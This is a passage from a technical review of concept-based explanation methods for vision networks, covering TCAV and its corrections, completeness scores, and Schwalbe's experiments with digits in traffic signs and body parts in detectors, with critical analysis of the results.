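Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were as expected: "red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Arms" was the most important concept for "dumbbell", consistent with an earlier study in which images generated to look like dumbbells to a network included an arm holding the weight. Other results pointed to bias in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and one ethnic group was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", with a stronger signal in layers closer to the output.

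Many of these tests used relative concept vectors, which contrast a concept with other concepts instead of with random images. The model for "striped", for example, learned to distinguish stripes from dots and meshes. A high TCAV score then means that the zebra score rises as an activation becomes more striped and less dotted or meshed, but it does not show how much texture matters overall.

Nobody knows for certain what GoogLeNet relies on, so Kim and colleagues also built a test case where they could estimate what a network relies on. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, the caption always named the right class. In the others, a random word replaced the right caption with a fixed probability, such as 30%. They trained four networks at different noise levels, then tested them on pictures without captions. The more a network had relied on the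 caption rather than the picture, the worse it should do on this test.

For cabs, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV scores showed that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

This comparison is the paper's best evidence that TCAV measures how much a network uses a concept, but the caption was easier to separate from the rest of the image than most real concepts are. It occupies its own part of the image, and Kim and colleagues trained the caption vector on images in which they had shuffled all the other pixels. The comparison also covers only two classes and four networks, and the paper presents the agreement in charts, without a measure of error.

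For comparison, 50 people looked at saliency maps for the same task. These maps highlight the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. The participants correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more in 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They did not make the same judgement from TCAV scores, so the study shows a weakness of saliency maps but doesn't establish that TCAV works better for human readers.

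TCAV also helped explain errors in a medical network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). The network often graded level 1 as level 2. TCAV gave a relatively high score for level 1 to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight at level 1.

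### Correcting for size, spread and fit

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, address two faults: TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities, and it gives a poor concept vector as much weight as a good one. They work with continuous concepts, such as the area of a cell nucleus. Instead of separating two groups of images, they use linear regression to find the direction in activation space along which the area increases most. Their bidirectional relevance, which Schwalbe calls normalised bidirectional relevance, is

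Br = R² × μ / σ,

where μ is the mean of the sensitivities and σ is their standard deviation. R² is the share of the variation in the concept that the regression accounts for. It approaches 1 for a good fit and is close to 0 if the layer does not encode the concept linearly.

The sensitivities of the three zebra images, 2.0, 0.2 and −1.0, have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.23. With an R² of 0.8, Br is 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.23 = 0.26. If the third sensitivity were −5.0, the mean would fall to −0.93 and Br to −0.25. The concept would then lower the class score on average, but the TCAV score would still be 0.67.

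Graziani and colleagues tested the measure on a network that classifies small patches of lymph node tissue as tumour or non-tumour with about 92% accuracy. The concepts were six measurements of the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei. Finally, they divided all the Br scores by the largest absolute value among the six.

| Concept | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast (how much neighbouring pixels differ) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
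| Correlation (how far neighbouring pixels vary together) | 0.1 | −1 |

By both measures, contrast pushes the prediction towards "tumour" and correlation pushes it away. Correlation's score of −1 means only that it had the strongest effect of the six concepts, since the division always gives the strongest concept a score of 1 or −1.

The correction made more difference for the Euler coefficient, a shape measure. Its regression fit was so unstable that Graziani and colleagues suspected its vectors were random directions. Over 30 repetitions, its TCAV score differed from 0.5 with a p-value of 0.01, exactly at their significance level, so the concept might have been accepted using TCAV alone. Its Br score, which is weighted by fit, was almost zero, with a p-value of 1.0, which ruled the concept out.

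A low Br can mean that the concept has little effect, that its effect varies between images, or that the layer encodes it badly. Because the formula divides by the spread of the sensitivities, Br would be the same if every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller, and undefined if they were all equal. Reporting the mean sensitivity and R² separately would make the results easier to interpret.

### Replacing the derivative with a step

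A derivative describes only an infinitely small change. Suppose part of the class score is max(0, a − 5), where a is the activation along the concept vector. At a = 4 the derivative is zero, so the concept seems to have no effect, but increasing a to 7 raises the score by 2.

Abid and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Explaining a Model's Mistakes*, take such a step. Their score is

CES(x) = p(f(x) + δv) − p(f(x)),

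where p is the predicted probability of the correct class and δ is the step size. The abbreviation stands for conceptual explanation score, although Schwalbe calls it the counterfactual explanation score. She presents it as a way to make TCAV more robust, but Abid and Zou developed it to explain single mistakes. If a network misclassifies a picture of a dog and the score for "snow" is high, adding snow would have made the correct answer more likely.

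Abid and Zou tested this on seven networks with known faults. Each network learned to recognise five kinds of animal from 750 images, in which one animal always appeared with the same second concept. In one network's training images, every dog was in snow. Abid and Zou then gave each network 50 images of that animal without the second concept and ranked about 156 concepts by their scores. For the dog network, "snow" was in the top three for every image, whereas three concepts chosen at random would include it about 2% of the time. For most of the other networks, the second concept was in the top three for more than 90% of images. The rate was below 60% for two networks, which Abid and Zou attribute to concepts that vary a lot in appearance, such as carpets, or take up little of the image, such as horses. Adding up the scores of five images at a time raised both rates above 80%.

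This is stronger evidence than agreement with expectations, because the experimenters planted the faults themselves. The faults were extreme, as the training data contained no exceptions.

The method's weak point is its step size, δ. Abid and Zou use δ = 10,000 and say that the results do not depend much on it. They do not state the length of their concept vectors, but if the vectors have length 1, such a step would move the activation far beyond anything a real image produces. The network's response there may be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary images.

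### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

With either correction, the result still depends on the concept vector, and therefore on the images used to train it. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that TCAV scores may depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of non-concept images. *ICON decomposition* cites earlier studies in which small changes to the concept images substantially shifted importance scores, and neighbouring layers of the same network gave inconsistent scores.

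*GCAV* (2025) proposes a method to reduce the differences in scores between layers, and reports a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores across layers, divided by their mean). But greater consistency is an improvement only if the differences were noise. Kim and colleagues found that textures influenced the output in earlier layers and ethnicity in later ones. This pattern is plausible, and a method that evens out the scores might hide it.

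*ICON decomposition* also points out that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts. Suppose filter 2 responds to arms and the class score depends on that filter alone, so the gradient is (0, 1) for every image. If hands and arms usually appear together in the training pictures, the vector for "hand" might be (0.8, 0.6). Its sensitivity is then 0.6 for every image and its TCAV score is 1, although the class score does not depend on hands. New random images would hardly change the TCAV score, so "hand" would pass the significance test. A high TCAV score is therefore evidence that the network uses something in the concept pictures, but not necessarily the concept the researcher had in mind.

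### Completeness

TCAV scores one concept at a time, so ten concepts can all have high scores and still leave out most of what the network needs for its decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues address this problem in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They insert a bottleneck after the chosen layer and measure how much of the network's accuracy remains when the later layers receive only the information in a given set of concepts.

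1. At each map position, calculate the dot product of the activation and each concept vector, and set values below a threshold to zero. After rescaling, these are the concept scores.
2. Train a small network g to turn the concept scores back into a full set of activations.
3. Pass these activations through the original later layers, which stay unchanged, and record the accuracy.

The last convolutional layers of VGG16 output 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers per image. With ten concepts, only 490 numbers pass through the bottleneck. The completeness score is

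η = (accuracy with the bottleneck − chance) / (original accuracy − chance),

using the best g that training can find. Suppose a network with 50 equally common classes has an accuracy of 90%, which falls to 81% with the bottleneck. Chance is 2%, so η = (0.81 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.90.

Completeness can detect concepts that TCAV misses. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two concepts, so its output is 1 if exactly one of them is present. One smooth function that does this is c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂. Its derivative with respect to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is 1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. If both cases are equally common in the class, the TCAV score for the first concept is 0.5 and its mean sensitivity is zero, so Br is also zero. Yet the two concepts together fully determine the output, so their joint completeness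 is 1. Either one alone has a completeness of 0, because it predicts the output no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values from game theory. A concept's share is the increase in completeness from adding it to the set, averaged over all orders in which the concepts could be added. In the XOR example, each concept gets 0.5.

Their method also learns the concept vectors, training them together with g. In an Inception V3 network that recognises 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, the method found 70 vectors, or 53 after they removed near-duplicates. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a range of training settings. In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, but that task has only two classes.

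A high completeness score means that the concepts are sufficient for the task, but not that the network uses them. Suppose a network recognises zebras only by their shape, but its layer also encodes stripes. The function g can learn to turn the score for "striped" into activations typical of a zebra's shape, and the later layers will then output "zebra". The set appears complete even though the original network did not use the stripes. The formula also compares predictions with the correct labels, not with the original network's predictions, so the network could make different mistakes with and without g and still have the same accuracy.

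Complete sets are not unique either. One could replace the vectors for "grass" and "fur" with "grass plus fur" and "grass minus fur" without losing completeness, because g can recover the two original concept scores from their sum and difference. (In practice this holds only approximately, because the threshold in step 1 removes some information.) Without the threshold, even 512 random directions in a layer with 512 filters would form a complete set, since g could reconstruct every activation from them. A completeness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of concepts.

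A complete set of concepts also doesn't have to make sense to people. Yeh and colleagues show that, under very strict conditions, principal component analysis finds vectors that maximise a score closely related to completeness. This standard technique finds the directions in which data vary most, which seldom match anything people have a name for. Schwalbe describes a criticism of networks with built-in concept bottlenecks: correlations between concepts let a unit pass on information beyond the concept it is named for, and this information may have no meaning to humans.

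To make the concepts readable, Yeh and colleagues also train each vector to lie close to a group of image patches and far from the other vectors. They tested the method on artificial images with 15 kinds of shape, five of which determined the correct answers. For each vector, participants saw the ten closest patches and named the shape they had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis and 3.0 with ACE. The researchers did not run this test on the animal photographs, and the concept names there are their own interpretations, such as "grass" for a concept that matters for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

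## Digits in a traffic-sign classifier: the experiment of Schwalbe and Schels (2020)

Most of the measures described so far start from a trained concept model, so a badly trained model can distort them. Schwalbe and Schels saw how large this effect can be when they looked for digits in a small traffic-sign classifier. They tested whether the *Net2Vec* method also works on a minimal example, and which training settings it needs there. The experiment was part of a paper on how to argue that a neural network in a car is safe, which they presented in January 2020 at a congress on embedded software in Toulouse.

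### Definition and measures

Schwalbe and Schels begin with a vector w in a layer's activation space and project every activation onto the line along w, which reduces each activation to one number, its position on that line. They call w a concept embedding if this number correlates highly with the presence of a concept, possibly at a particular place in the image.

In the two-filter wheel example from the first section, the dot products with (2, 1) are 8, 9 and 9 for the patches with a wheel and 3, 2 and 2 for the others, which gives a correlation of 0.99 with the presence of a wheel. The correlation is 0.94 for the first filter alone, (1, 0), and 0.52 for the second alone. The definition sets no minimum correlation, so both (2, 1) and (1, 0) could count as embeddings of "wheel", with (2, 1) slightly better.

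The paper derives four measures from this definition.

- **Embedding quality** is the correlation itself. The value for the best vector indicates how well the network encodes the concept.
- **Detection strength** applies to a single image. The activation's position along the vector indicates how clearly the network detected the concept there.
- **Influence** is the directional derivative of the output along the vector, which is the same quantity as the conceptual sensitivity in TCAV.
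- **Sparsity** is the number of weights the vector can do without. Schwalbe and Schels suggest, cautiously, that it may indicate how complex the encoding is and how closely the layer's single filters match human concepts.

Schwalbe and Schels also mention that similar concepts have similar vectors, but they take this from *Net2Vec* and from Kim and colleagues. Their own experiment measures embedding quality and sparsity, not similarity. They could have compared the digit vectors, which all had the same size, to see, for instance, whether "3" is closer to "8" than to "1".

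### The classifier and its labels

The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of more than 50,000 close-up photographs of signs in 43 classes. Schwalbe and Schels used 15 of the classes and scaled every image to 48 × 48 pixels. Their network has four blocks, each with a 3 × 3 convolution and 2 × 2 max pooling, followed by two fully connected blocks and an output layer. It classified 98.2% of the signs correctly.

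The concepts were the digits on five kinds of speed-limit sign. The network outputs the class of a sign, such as "30 km/h", and has no output for the digit "3". But the signs for 30 and 50 km/h differ only in their first digit, so a network that tells them apart must process information about digits somewhere.

Nobody had to mark the digits by hand. The benchmark gives the class of each sign and a box around it, and German signs follow a standard layout, so a digit always has almost the same position inside the box. In her dissertation, Schwalbe lists the resulting labels. Every digit gets an area 12 pixels wide and 18 high. On a 30 km/h sign, the area for the 3 starts 14 pixels from the left edge and the area for the 0 starts 24 pixels from it. (Her table has the horizontal and vertical coordinates the other way round, which would put the 0 below the 3.)

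For each digit, the training and test sets contained seven images with the digit for every three without it. False alarms on other signs therefore lower the score, unlike in the mask task in *Net2Vec*, where every image contained the concept.

### Windows instead of single positions

*Net2Vec* predicts a concept from one map position at a time. According to Schwalbe, this failed in the traffic-sign network because no single position held enough information to tell a 3 from a 5. The two digits have the same lower half, so a position that depends mainly on that half has nearly the same activations for both.

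The problem comes from the size of the image area that each map position depends on. The experiment used the third convolutional layer, which follows two pooling steps, so neighbouring map positions are four pixels apart in the image. Each position can depend on an area of at most 18 × 18 pixels. A whole digit can fit into that area, but pixels near the edge of the area usually affect the activation much less than pixels near its centre. The area that mainly determines the activation is therefore considerably smaller than a digit.

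Schwalbe and Schels gave the concept model a window three positions wide and four high, which corresponds to about 12 × 16 pixels. The model has a separate weight for each filter at each of the 12 positions, so a layer with 64 filters would require 768 weights instead of 64. The model moves across the map like any other convolutional filter and applies a sigmoid at the end, as in *Net2Vec*. Its weights together form the concept vector.

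A window has to fit the size of the concept. This works for the digits, which are always the same size, but legs in a street scene vary in size. Schwalbe notes that near, middle-distance and far legs would have to be treated as separate concepts, each with its own window. She later tried fitted windows for five body parts in AlexNet and VGG16 and found no significant benefit over single positions. This is plausible for larger networks, because positions in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the image. For her later work, Schwalbe went back to single positions and ordinary masks.

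### Predicting the centre of a digit

The second change was to have the model decide whether a position is the centre of a window containing the digit, instead of marking every position that the digit covers. In a map of about 12 × 12 positions, a 30 km/h sign then has only one correct position, and all the others count as background.

With this target, a prediction one step from the centre is as wrong as one in the corner of the image, so Schwalbe and Schels also tried graded labels. The label at each position is the IoU between the digit's area and a window centred there. If the digit fills exactly one 3 × 4 window, the labels around its centre are as follows.

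| Distance from the centre | Intersection | Union | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| One step down | 9 | 15 | 0.60 |
| One step to the right | 8 | 16 | 0.50 |
| One step right and one down | 6 | 18 | 0.33 |
| Two steps to the right | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |

The calculation assumes that only one instance of the concept is nearby. Schwalbe gives this as a condition for using graded labels, and the two zeros on a 100 km/h sign violate it.

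### Smooth set IoU

Ordinary set IoU needs a cut-off, usually 0.5, to turn predictions into masks. Schwalbe and Schels used a version without one:

smooth set IoU = (Σ L · M + 1) / (Σ (L + M − L · M) + 1).

L is the correct label of a pixel, M is the prediction between 0 and 1, and both sums run over all pixels of all test images. If every M is either 0 or 1, the sums are the pooled intersection and union. The added 1s prevent a division by zero when an image set contains no concept pixels and the model predicts none. They hardly change the score on a large test set.

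Suppose a digit covers 12 pixels, and the model predicts 0.5 for each of them and 0 everywhere else. The first sum is 12 × 0.5 = 6 and the second is 12 + 6 − 6 = 12, so the score is 7 / 13, or 0.54. If the 12 predictions rose from 0.49 to 0.51, the smooth score would rise from 0.53 to 0.55, while ordinary set IoU with a cut-off of 0.5 would jump from 0 to 1. Because the smooth score changes gradually, it can also serve as a training loss, which was one of the paper's proposals.

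The drawback is that different errors can produce the same score. A model that predicts 1 for six of the 12 pixels and 0 for the rest also scores 7 / 13. The first model detected the whole digit with low confidence, while the second detected half of it with full confidence and missed the rest.

A map of predicted centres cannot be compared directly with a digit's area. Schwalbe and Schels therefore scaled the map up to image size, enlarged each predicted point to an area and added up the values before calculating the score.

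### Results for the digit 3

The paper compares four training losses. Binary cross-entropy and mean squared error are standard. The third is the negative of smooth set IoU. The fourth, which Schwalbe calls the intersection loss, comes from the code of *Net2Vec*. It rewards high predictions on concept pixels and low predictions on the background, like cross-entropy but without the logarithms. The printed equation in *Net2Vec* also lacks the logarithms, so their absence there was probably not a misprint.

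Schwalbe and Schels combined these losses with graded labels and with a weighting that makes the rare concept pixels count more. They trained each version from both ordinary initial weights and pretrained weights. To pretrain the concept model, they cut windows out of the activation maps, half with the digit and half without, and trained the model to tell the two groups apart. It reached 91% accuracy. They then continued training from these weights on complete maps.

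The table gives the smooth set IoU for the digit 3, averaged over ten runs.

| Loss | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Cross-entropy, graded labels | 0.421 | 0.050 |
| Cross-entropy, weighted, graded labels | failed | 0.198 |
| Squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, weighted | 0.223 | 0.099 |
| Intersection loss | 0.313 | 0.016 |
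| Intersection loss, weighted | 0.308 | 0.138 |
| Intersection loss, graded labels | 0.305 | 0.011 |
| Intersection loss, weighted, graded labels | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| Smooth IoU loss | 0.264 | 0.325 |

"Failed" means that the calculation became numerically unstable. Weighted cross-entropy without graded labels also failed from both starting points. The variance between runs was below 0.004 in every case, so the standard error of each average is at most 0.02. Most of the differences between the two columns are many times larger than that.

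With pretraining, cross-entropy went from near-total failure to the best result in the table, and squared error went from 0.025 to the second best. Smooth IoU loss was the best choice without pretraining, but pretraining made it worse. Schwalbe's dissertation says that pretraining improved the results for every loss, which the table does not support. Schwalbe and Schels report that weighting and graded labels helped only the smooth IoU loss. This is true of the pretrained models, where that loss improved only when both were used. Without pretraining, weighting also raised the score for squared error, but only to 0.099.

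### Why pretraining made such a difference

Schwalbe and Schels attribute the failures to a mismatch between the losses and the score. Cross-entropy and squared error penalize a prediction next to the true centre as much as one at the far end of the image. The near miss gets a much better final score, however, because its enlarged area still overlaps the digit. They argue that smooth IoU loss reduces this mismatch, which would explain why it did best without any pretraining.

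This is probably not the whole explanation. Graded labels give partial credit to near misses, so they should have helped, but they lowered the score for cross-entropy from both starting points. Schwalbe and Schels say the problem persists even with graded labels, but they don't show why.

The imbalance between concept and background probably matters too. Only about one position in 144 is a centre, so training with most losses could produce a model that predicts an empty map, which the weighting in *Net2Vec* is meant to prevent. An empty map has a smooth set IoU close to zero, the worst possible value, so training on that loss cannot produce such a model. Pretraining on equal numbers of windows also prevents this, at least at the start. Schwalbe gives imbalance as the reason for introducing both methods.

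The shape of the sigmoid makes it hard to recover from an empty map. Suppose the prediction at a true centre has fallen to 0.01. The slope of the loss with respect to the weighted sum determines how strongly training corrects this error. It is 0.99 for cross-entropy, about 0.02 for squared error and about 0.01 for the intersection loss. Without pretraining, the plain versions of these losses scored 0.094, 0.025 and 0.016 respectively. These scores are consistent with training getting stuck near an empty map, though three values are not much evidence.

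The training settings may also have contributed. According to Schwalbe, the experiment already used a newer optimiser, Adam, but kept *Net2Vec*'s learning rate of 0.0001 and batch size of 64. In later tests on body parts, she found that Adam with a learning rate ten times higher and batches of eight images did much better than the original *Net2Vec* settings. She did not repeat the digit experiment with the new learning rate and batch size, so it is unknown how much of the gap they would have closed.

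### The effect of enlarging the predictions

For smooth IoU loss, the paper also gives scores without the enlargement step. They are 0.047 with pretraining and 0.093 without it, compared with 0.264 and 0.325 after enlarging. The concept models were the same, so the scoring method alone changed the results by a factor of three to six.

For example, if a digit covers 12 map positions and the model marks only the correct centre, the IoU is 1 / 12, or about 0.08. Expanding the marked point into a 3 × 4 window covers the digit exactly and raises the IoU to 1. Schwalbe and Schels conclude that smooth IoU loss leads the model to mark a few positions well inside the digit instead of its full area.

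The lower scores also come from predictions converted to 0 or 1, so some of the drop may be due to uncertain predictions that fell below the cut-off. Either way, a score of 0.3 in this experiment means something different from a set IoU of 0.3 in *Net2Vec*, where nothing was enlarged.

### How many weights the vectors need

In all the versions that trained successfully, Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half of the weights in the concept vector to zero, and the score rose. They see this as a sign that one could make the vectors even sparser or enforce sparsity during training.

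This does not mean that the digit needs fewer than half of the filters, because each filter has 12 weights, one for every position in the window. A vector could lose half of its weights and still use every filter, for example if each filter mattered only in the upper or the lower half of the window. *Net2Vec* has one weight per filter, so its figure of 16 out of 256 for an average object is a count of filters. Schwalbe and Schels do not report how many filters lost all their weights.

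The improvement suggests that many of the weights had learned noise, much as extra filters lowered the scores for parts and materials in *Net2Vec*. The number of useful weights therefore depends partly on how well training worked, which makes it a poor measure of how complex the network's own encoding is.

### Low scores and badly trained concept models

Researchers often attribute a low score to the network. *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on computing concept vectors faster, states the usual rule that if a concept model separates the concept images poorly from random ones, the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. By that rule, someone who had tried only cross-entropy with ordinary starting weights and got a score of 0.094 would have concluded that the traffic-sign network did not encode the digit 3.

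That conclusion would have been wrong, because the same kind of concept model scored 0.473 on the same layer of the same network when given a better starting point. The network could also hardly reach 98.2% accuracy if it confused 30 with 50 km/h signs. Since the later layers get all their information about an image through the third layer, that layer must contain the information needed to distinguish the two signs, though this argument alone does not show that a linear model can extract it.

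Repeating the training would not have revealed the mistake, because the ten runs agreed closely with each other even though all of them did badly. Agreement between runs shows only that the procedure gives consistent results.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) gives a later example of scores that depend on the concept model. It examines networks that recognise individual animals and compares three ways of finding a concept vector in the same layers. One subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. For the animal's sex, this vector scored at most 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, which both optimise a decision boundary, did substantially better and agreed almost exactly with each other. Their agreement suggests that the result depends little on the method once training works properly.

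Even the cut-off for the final mask can matter. When Schwalbe looked for ankles in EfficientDet D1, an object detector, the set IoU was 0.059 with the usual cut-off of 0.5 and 0.142 with a cut-off of 0.16. The concept vector was the same in both cases. (She chose the second cut-off because it gave the best score on the validation images, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new ones.)

A high score also does not determine the direction of the vector. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts it tested, because the layers had far more dimensions than there were images. When separation is perfect and large weights are not penalised, the loss has no minimum, so different optimisers may end at different vectors. Schwalbe and Schels note that the support vector machine used by Kim and colleagues makes the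 result closer to unique, but they chose a convolution because it can also become an extra output when one retrains the network to encode a concept.

Embedding quality is therefore best understood as a lower limit. A linear model can score at least 0.473, and a better-trained one might score higher. To support the claim that a layer lacks a concept, one would have to try several losses and starting points, and show that the same procedure succeeds for a concept the layer is known to encode.

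### What the digit experiment leaves open

The network is tiny compared with those used for object detection, and the signs fill the image, face the camera and look almost identical within each class. Schwalbe and Schels call the experiment a minimal example and name pedestrian detection as the next step. They tabulate results only for the digit 3, so the paper does not show whether the same losses work best for a 1, which is much narrower, or for a 0, which can occur twice on one sign.

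The test set also does little to check whether the concept model can tell digits apart, because seven in ten images contain a 3. In 100 images, a model that perfectly marked the first digit of every speed-limit sign, whichever digit it was, would find the 3 in all 70 images that contain one and raise at most 30 false alarms. Its set IoU would be at least 70 / 100 = 0.70, well above the best score in the table, although it could not distinguish a 3 from a 5. The scores therefore mostly reflect how precisely and how confidently the models marked a digit's area. The 91% accuracy on balanced windows might be better evidence, but the paper does not report how many of the windows without a 3 showed another digit.

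This is hard to fix with real signs. In the German benchmark, a 3 appears on only one kind of speed-limit sign, so the concept "3" and the class "30 km/h" apply to the same images. The static labels make it worse, since the 3 always has a 0 to its right and the same red ring around it. A 3 × 4 window can depend on an image area of up to 26 × 30 pixels, which includes much of that 0.

*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) uses artificial images to avoid such overlaps. Its data set has 7,227 signs that freely combine shapes, colours and symbols on random backgrounds, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow, triangular 100 km/h sign. On real roads, every octagonal sign has the word "STOP" on it, so no set of ordinary photographs could separate the two concepts. The artificial signs can separate them, but they look unlike any of the network's training images, so a concept model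 might do badly on them for that reason alone.

There is also evidence that networks use these combinations when they can. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested a network whose decisions pass through named concepts, using photographs of real signs from several continents. In each of three trials, 49 of the 244 combinations of shape, colours, pictogram and text were missing from the training images. When the network got the pictogram wrong on one of these new combinations, 69.6% of its answers were pictograms that had appeared with the same frame in training, compared with the 13.0% expected if the wrong answers had been random. That network learned its concepts during training, whereas Schwalbe and Schels added theirs afterwards, but a concept model for "3" could use the red ring in the same way. The ring would help it reject signs that have none, though it would not help it tell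 a 3 from a 5.

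## Body parts in three vision networks: similarity and size invariance

The traffic-sign digits all had the same size and nearly the same position, but body parts in photographs vary much more. A leg can fill half the picture or only a few pixels, and it can bend. In 2021, Schwalbe used concept vectors for body parts to test two expectations. Body parts that people consider related should have similar vectors, and a body part's vector should stay the same whether the person is near or far away.

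*Measuring Similarity and Other Properties of Learned Concepts in Deep Vision Networks* examines three networks. AlexNet and VGG16 are classifiers trained on ImageNet, and they received images of 224 × 224 pixels. Mask R-CNN is an object detector that also outlines each object it finds. It was trained on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and received images of 400 × 400 pixels.

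The five concepts were leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. MS COCO has no masks for them, but it marks keypoints such as eyes, elbows and knees on more than 150,000 people. Schwalbe turned these points into masks by drawing circles at the eyes, wrists (for "hand") and ankles (for "foot"), and lines along the arms and legs. The circles and lines grow with the person's height in the image. Continental's *hybrid_learning.datasets.custom.coco.mask_dataset.ConceptDataset*, which documents code for such masks, gives a default radius of 2.5% of that height, or about 4 cm on an adult. The 2021 paper gives 2.5% as the width. With a radius of 2.5%, the circle for an eye includes the eyebrow and part of the nose, while the circle for a hand misses the fingers.

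### Repairing Net2Vec for object parts

Schwalbe repeated the *Net2Vec* experiment with the original settings and got the same low scores for object parts, below 0.05 on average. A mask that marks every pixel can score as high. If legs fill 4% of the image, for example, that mask scores 0.04 for "leg".

The weighted loss in *Net2Vec* is one likely reason. It prevents empty masks by giving errors on concept pixels more weight, but this also means that marking too many pixels adds little to the loss. Suppose a hand covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, so an error on a hand pixel has a weight of 0.99 and an error on a background pixel has a weight of 0.01. The table compares two possible masks.

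| | Hand pixels marked | Background pixels marked | Weighted error | IoU | Dice loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous mask | 100 | 400 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Tight mask | 60 | 20 | 39.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The weighted error is ten times lower for the generous mask, although the tight one has a much better IoU. Schwalbe therefore tried the Dice loss from the last column,

1 − 2 · Σ L · M / (Σ L + Σ M),

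where L is the correct label of a pixel, M is the prediction, and the sums run over the pixels of an image. For masks of zeros and ones, the fraction equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). It rises whenever IoU rises, so the loss and the score favour the same masks.

She searched for better settings using all five body parts and several layers of AlexNet and VGG16, choosing first the optimiser, then the learning rate and batch size, and finally the loss. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did better than plain gradient descent and worked best with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 8 images instead of 64. Dice loss gave the most consistent results.

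Training took at most five passes through the images, compared with 30 in *Net2Vec*. Each pass included more updates because the batches were smaller, but the total number of updates was at most a third higher. Longer training is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

The method does not need activation thresholds, and leaving them out also made it usable on detectors. Calculating the thresholds exactly requires all of a filter's activations for the whole data set at once, which is impractical with a detector's large activation maps.

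### How well the networks encode body parts

With these settings, Schwalbe found convincing scores for all five concepts in Mask R-CNN. Hands and feet still scored poorly in the two classifiers, possibly because the masks were rough and the maps had low resolution. Her dissertation lists set IoU values for Mask R-CNN from a later run that used cross-entropy instead of Dice loss. The second column uses the cut-off that scored best on the validation images.

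| Concept | Cut-off 0.5 | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.184 |

"Eye" scores more than three times as high as "wrist" at the usual cut-off, even though both masks consist of small circles. Some of this difference may come from the masks and photographs. When a person faces the camera, the circles around the eyes can merge into one larger patch, and close-ups often show a face but no wrists.

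Mask R-CNN did much better than the classifiers, and Schwalbe suggests that body parts may require a larger network. But unlike the classifiers, Mask R-CNN also learned to detect people and received larger images. The experiment cannot separate these three explanations.

### Similarity as a test

Schwalbe trained each concept model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the training images each time. She calculated the mean cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of concepts, and no value was negative. "Eye" was the least similar to the other concepts, while "hand" was close to "arm" and "foot" was close to "leg". The concepts were less similar to each other in later layers, where the concept models also scored better.

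In her dissertation, Schwalbe explains why such similarities could matter for safety. She distinguishes similarity in appearance from similarity in behaviour. Arms and legs are similar in both ways, because they look alike and can suddenly stretch out, making the person take up more space. If a network's encoding contradicts similarities in appearance, the network may be relying on irrelevant visual features. If the encoding contradicts similarities in behaviour, the network may treat a backpack as part of the person's back rather than as an object that can move separately.

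The dissertation compares the results with three assumptions:

- Body parts are not opposites, so their cosines should not be negative.
- Arms, legs, hands and feet should be more similar to each other than to eyes.
- "Arm" should be most similar to "hand", and "leg" to "foot", because hands and feet belong to those limbs.

All three networks met these assumptions. A network would have failed if a cosine had been negative or if an arm had been closer to an eye than to a leg. Schwalbe adds that equal similarities between all the concepts would also be a bad sign, because the network would not encode the difference between parts that can stretch out and parts that cannot. She does not say how large the differences must be, so a network could pass with a gap of 0.01.

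The last two assumptions would be unlikely to hold by chance. Five concepts form ten pairs, six of which don't include "eye". If the ten cosines were in random order, those six would be the highest in one case out of 210. In only about one case in 1,600 would those six be the highest and "arm" and "leg" also have the right nearest neighbours.

The assumption about negative cosines is much easier to meet. All five masks lie on people, so every concept model has to separate people from walls, grass and sky. Suppose each concept vector is the sum of a shared "person" vector and a vector specific to that concept, and that all these component vectors are equally long and mutually orthogonal. Then every pair of concepts has a cosine of 0.5, even though the concepts have nothing in common except that they occur on people.

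The 2021 paper mentions only one expected relation before its results, that legs are similar to arms. The full list of assumptions comes from the dissertation, which appeared a year later, and this is another reason for caution. A stricter test would set the expected ranking and the minimum differences before calculating the cosines.

The test also did not distinguish between the networks, since all three passed, even AlexNet, which was not trained to detect pedestrians. The experiment therefore does not show whether networks with the wrong similarities make more mistakes. For now, the test is best suited to finding gross errors, such as swapped labels or a layer that barely encodes the concepts.

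### Meaning, adjacency or weak concept models

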